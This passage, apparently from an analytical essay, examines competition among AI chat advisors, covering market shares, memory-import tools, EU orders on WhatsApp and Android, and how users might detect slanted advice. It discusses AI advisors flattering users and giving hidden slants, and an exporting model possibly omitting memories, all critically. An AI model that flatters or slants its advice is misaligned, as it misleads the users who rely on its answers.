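| Grok | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| Copilot | 1.5% | Not counted |
| Perplexity | 0.9% | 0.9% |

*ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) had reported an even lower figure for ChatGPT in June. The website count leaves out app use and the use of Copilot inside Windows or Office. Graphite's 5 percent for Gemini looks low for an app that had more than 750 million monthly users at the end of 2025. Neither column lists Meta AI or the AI answers on Google's search pages.

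Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the results. The website figures give about 3,900 and Graphite's give about 6,700. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated, so this one qualifies by either estimate.

ChatGPT's share of website visits fell from 71.8 percent in October 2025 to 56.4 percent in September 2026 because Gemini and Claude grew faster. Claude's growth sped up early in 2026, after its ad-free campaign and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and the app reached the top of Apple's US App Store. Some people evidently choose an advisor partly for its provider's conduct, but ChatGPT's visits still rose slightly during 2026.

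Visit counts don't measure how many people use more than one advisor, because someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini adds to both totals. ChatGPT's steady traffic is equally consistent with people adding a second advisor and with newcomers starting with Gemini. The difference matters because someone who already uses two advisors can compare their answers and easily leave either one.

### What keeps people where they are

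According to Android Authority, people tend to stick with one chatbot to keep their saved memories and past chats. If the tenant switched advisors, she would have to explain her lease, her landlord's habits and the tone she likes all over again. She would also have to reconnect her email and calendar and decide whether to trust another company with them.

Defaults influence which advisor people use before they make any choice. Gemini responds to "Hey Google" on Android phones. In WhatsApp, Meta AI has its own icon, which users in Turkey could not remove, according to Mondaq's *Turkish Competition Board Imposes Interim Measures On Meta Over WhatsApp Access Restrictions*. Habit then keeps people with the default, because someone who gets acceptable answers has little reason to look elsewhere.

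### Moving from ChatGPT to Claude

Providers that want their rivals' customers have built tools to lower these costs. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* describes the process, which for the tenant would go roughly like this:

1. She opens Claude's memory settings, starts an import and copies a prompt that Anthropic has written.
2. She checks that ChatGPT's memory is on and pastes the prompt into a new chat. It asks for every stored memory and anything else ChatGPT has learned about her, in her own words where possible.
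3. ChatGPT writes out a list. She copies it and deletes anything she would rather not share.
4. She pastes the list into Claude and adds it to memory.
5. Claude turns the text into separate entries, which can take up to 24 hours, and she checks them.

The title of Engadget's guide overstates what she can transfer, because only the list of memories moves and her old chats stay behind. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* warns that the feature is experimental and that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work. Her dispute over the deposit is such a detail, so she might have to add it by hand.

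The old provider has some control over the move because its model writes the list of what it remembers about the user. Anthropic's prompt asks ChatGPT to confirm that nothing is missing, but the same model that wrote the list gives the confirmation. Nobody has shown that a provider tampers with these lists. A user who has forgotten what she told the model would find an accidental omission as hard to spot as a deliberate one.

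Google's tool can move the chats too. Users can upload archives from ChatGPT or Claude, up to five files a day and 5 GB per file, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. Particle.news' *Google Rolls Out Gemini Tools To Import AI Memories and Chat History* notes that images and attachments do not transfer. OpenAI says a ChatGPT archive can take up to seven days to arrive. In April 2026 Google did not offer the import in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

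Moving chats to another provider gives a second company a copy of them, and Google may use the chats it receives to train its models. Even within ChatGPT, OpenAI says that uploading an archive to another account provides a file to refer to but doesn't restore the separate chats, memories or custom instructions.

The toy model can show what an imperfect import is worth. Suppose the switching cost is

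s = a + (1 − k) × m × t

where a is the effort of moving, m is the value her history gains each month, t is the number of months, and k is the share that survives the move. With invented values of 2 for a and 0.5 for m, a user of two years faces a cost of 14 if nothing survives. If 60 percent survives, the cost is 6.8. With the hosted advisor worth 100 and its rival 95, the provider's room for slant falls from 19 to about 12.

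The import also narrows the gap in switching cost between old and new users. It lowers the switching cost for someone who joined a month ago from 2.5 to 2.2. A provider that wanted to give slanted advice mainly to long-standing users would have less room to do so.

### Shared protocols and the right to take data away

The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024 and OpenAI and Google later adopted, is a shared standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. It lets 200 toolmakers and five AI companies each build to the standard once, for a total of 205 implementations, where they might otherwise need 1,000 separate connections, one for each pair. If the tenant's calendar supports the protocol, it can work with her next advisor as well as her current one. She still has to grant permission again, and the protocol does not transfer the memories her current advisor has stored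 about her.

Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people obtain the personal data they have given a company in a machine-readable form and pass it to another company. Regulators interpret this to include records of what someone did on a service, but not what the company inferred about them. A user's chats with an advisor would count, but the service's guesses about the user's income or mood probably would not. The new provider doesn't have to accept the data.

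### The dispute over WhatsApp

Rivals also need a way to reach users, and Meta controls an important one, WhatsApp. ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke used to answer people there through the interface that businesses use to message customers. Meta had encouraged this and given some AI companies technical help.

On October 15, 2025, Meta banned general-purpose assistants from the WhatsApp interface. The ban applied immediately to new assistants and from January 15, 2026 to existing ones, leaving only Meta AI. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes what followed. The Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened an investigation in December 2025. Meta let its rivals back in March 2026 for a fee, but the Commission considered the fee equivalent to a ban. On June 9, it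 ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days and maintain it until the case ends.

The Commission has rarely used such interim orders, but it argued that a final decision could come too late to help companies that had already left the market. Meta said it would appeal. It complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get for free a product that many European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). This complaint is somewhat persuasive for OpenAI, but less so for a start-up like Luzia.

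The Commission has since published the full decision. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the decision rejects Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical strain justified the ban. The order can last up to three years while the investigation continues. Turkey's competition authority has imposed interim measures over the same ban and opened its own investigation.

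### Opening Android

The EU has gone further with Google under the Digital Markets Act, which sets special duties for the largest platforms. On July 16, 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to give rival assistants the same access to 11 Android features that Gemini has. Users will be able to start a rival assistant by voice and have it act in other apps. About 60 percent of EU smartphone users have an Android phone. A second order requires Google to share anonymized search data, and the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) confirms that chatbots with a search function qualify to receive it.

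Giving other assistants the same access to Android as Gemini lets them see and do a lot on a user's phone. The Hacker News' *E.U. Orders Google to Open Android Mic, Camera and Screen* (2026) explains that Google may require certification for five of the eleven features. A certified assistant could read and draft emails, send texts and place calls. Google cannot require certification for the other six, which include continuous use of the microphone, camera and screen, though users must still consent. These rules make it easier to leave Gemini, but whichever advisor the tenant picks could see far more of her life than a website she types into.

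Google must make most of the changes by August 1, 2027, and start sharing search data in January 2027. It appealed both decisions to the EU's General Court in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing* quotes the company's objection that the orders would expose people's searches "without sufficient anonymization" and weaken Android's security. The orders remain in force during the appeal unless the court suspends them.

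Apple responded to the same law by announcing that it would not offer its new Siri AI in the EU when iOS 27 launched. MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026) reports that Apple says regulators rejected every solution it proposed, while the Commission says Apple failed to develop a secure one and asked for an exemption. Either way, a law meant to widen choice left Europeans with one fewer option, at least at first.

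### What rival providers share

Users can escape one company's decision by switching, but not a decision that reaches every company. Of the seven assistants in the table, only DeepSeek is not American, so US companies receive about 96 percent of the website visits. Washington restricted both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June 2026. A simple formula shows why more rivals would not have helped much:

chance of losing every advisor = c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

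Here n is the number of advisors, p is the chance that any one fails by itself in a given year, and c is the chance of an event that stops them all. If p is 2 percent, the chance that three fully independent advisors all fail in the same year is about eight in a million. If c is 1 percent, the chance of losing all three is just over 1 percent, and adding a fourth barely changes it.

Providers depend on one another and on common suppliers, as well as on governments. Google has invested in Anthropic and rents it computing power, and most providers buy Nvidia's chips. Copilot and Perplexity run partly on other companies' models. A tenant who distrusts an answer from ChatGPT and switches to Copilot may therefore still be using an OpenAI model.

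Models from different providers can share errors and slants as well as suppliers. Developers train on much of the same public text, and some train on other models' answers, so the same problem can appear in several models without any coordination. In the Oversight Board's tests, several Western models were reluctant to mock certain foreign rulers. Grok was not, so switching would have helped, but only for users who chose Grok or another model without that reluctance.

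### When comparing answers works

The tenant can discover a slant by comparison only if she checks another advisor, that advisor does not share the slant, and she recognizes the difference as a slant. Suppose she checks one question in 50 with a rival, the rival lacks the slant half the time, and she recognizes it one time in five. She then has a 0.2 percent chance of catching each slanted answer. Her chance of catching at least one is 2 percent over ten slanted answers and 63 percent over 500. If the rival always shares the slant, her chance is zero.

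Journalists and researchers can do some of the checking for her by comparing advisors and publishing what they find. This also helps people who never compare advisors themselves, though it would probably miss a slant aimed at a few accounts. Even when advisors clearly disagree, she can't tell from the disagreement which one is wrong. She would have to read the deposit law or ask a person who knows it, as she would have done without an advisor.

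### Competing for approval

Competition rewards providers for giving users what they like, and people like flattery. In the toy model, the tenant compares advisors by how much their advice seems to be worth, which can differ from its actual worth. An honest advisor worth 100 that tells her she will probably lose her case may seem worth 90. A flatterer worth 80 that calls her claim strong may seem worth 105. She then switches to the flatterer, and the honest provider loses a customer because it gave her an accurate answer.

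People in the trial of GPT-4o's flattering update apparently liked it, but the public soon rejected it. Competition probably discourages flattery that people notice and encourages a milder kind that they enjoy without noticing. The same goes for other features. Anthropic could win customers by promising no ads because anyone can see an ad, whereas a provider that removed a hidden slant would gain little because its customers never knew the slant was there.

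### A public advisor

A government, or a public body such as a university, could run an advisor too. It would not need to sell ads or keep people chatting. Its faults would probably differ from those of the companies' advisors, which would make comparing them more useful. If it ran an open-weight model on machines in its own country, a foreign government could not easily shut it off with an export order. It would limit how far the companies could slant their advice only if its own advice were nearly as good.

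A government-run advisor would still have a provider with the same four powers, and that provider would be closer to the state. When police request chats from OpenAI, the company's lawyers can object, but a ministry asking another part of the same government might meet less resistance. Ministers would be tempted to soften answers about their own record, and each new government would inherit the query logs. Public broadcasters limit this kind of pressure with independent boards and budgets fixed for several years. A public advisor could adopt the same safeguards and publish its system prompt.

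These protections depend on the government respecting them, so a public advisor is safer when people have other choices. For example, a tenant who rents from the city would have good reason to ask a private advisor as well.
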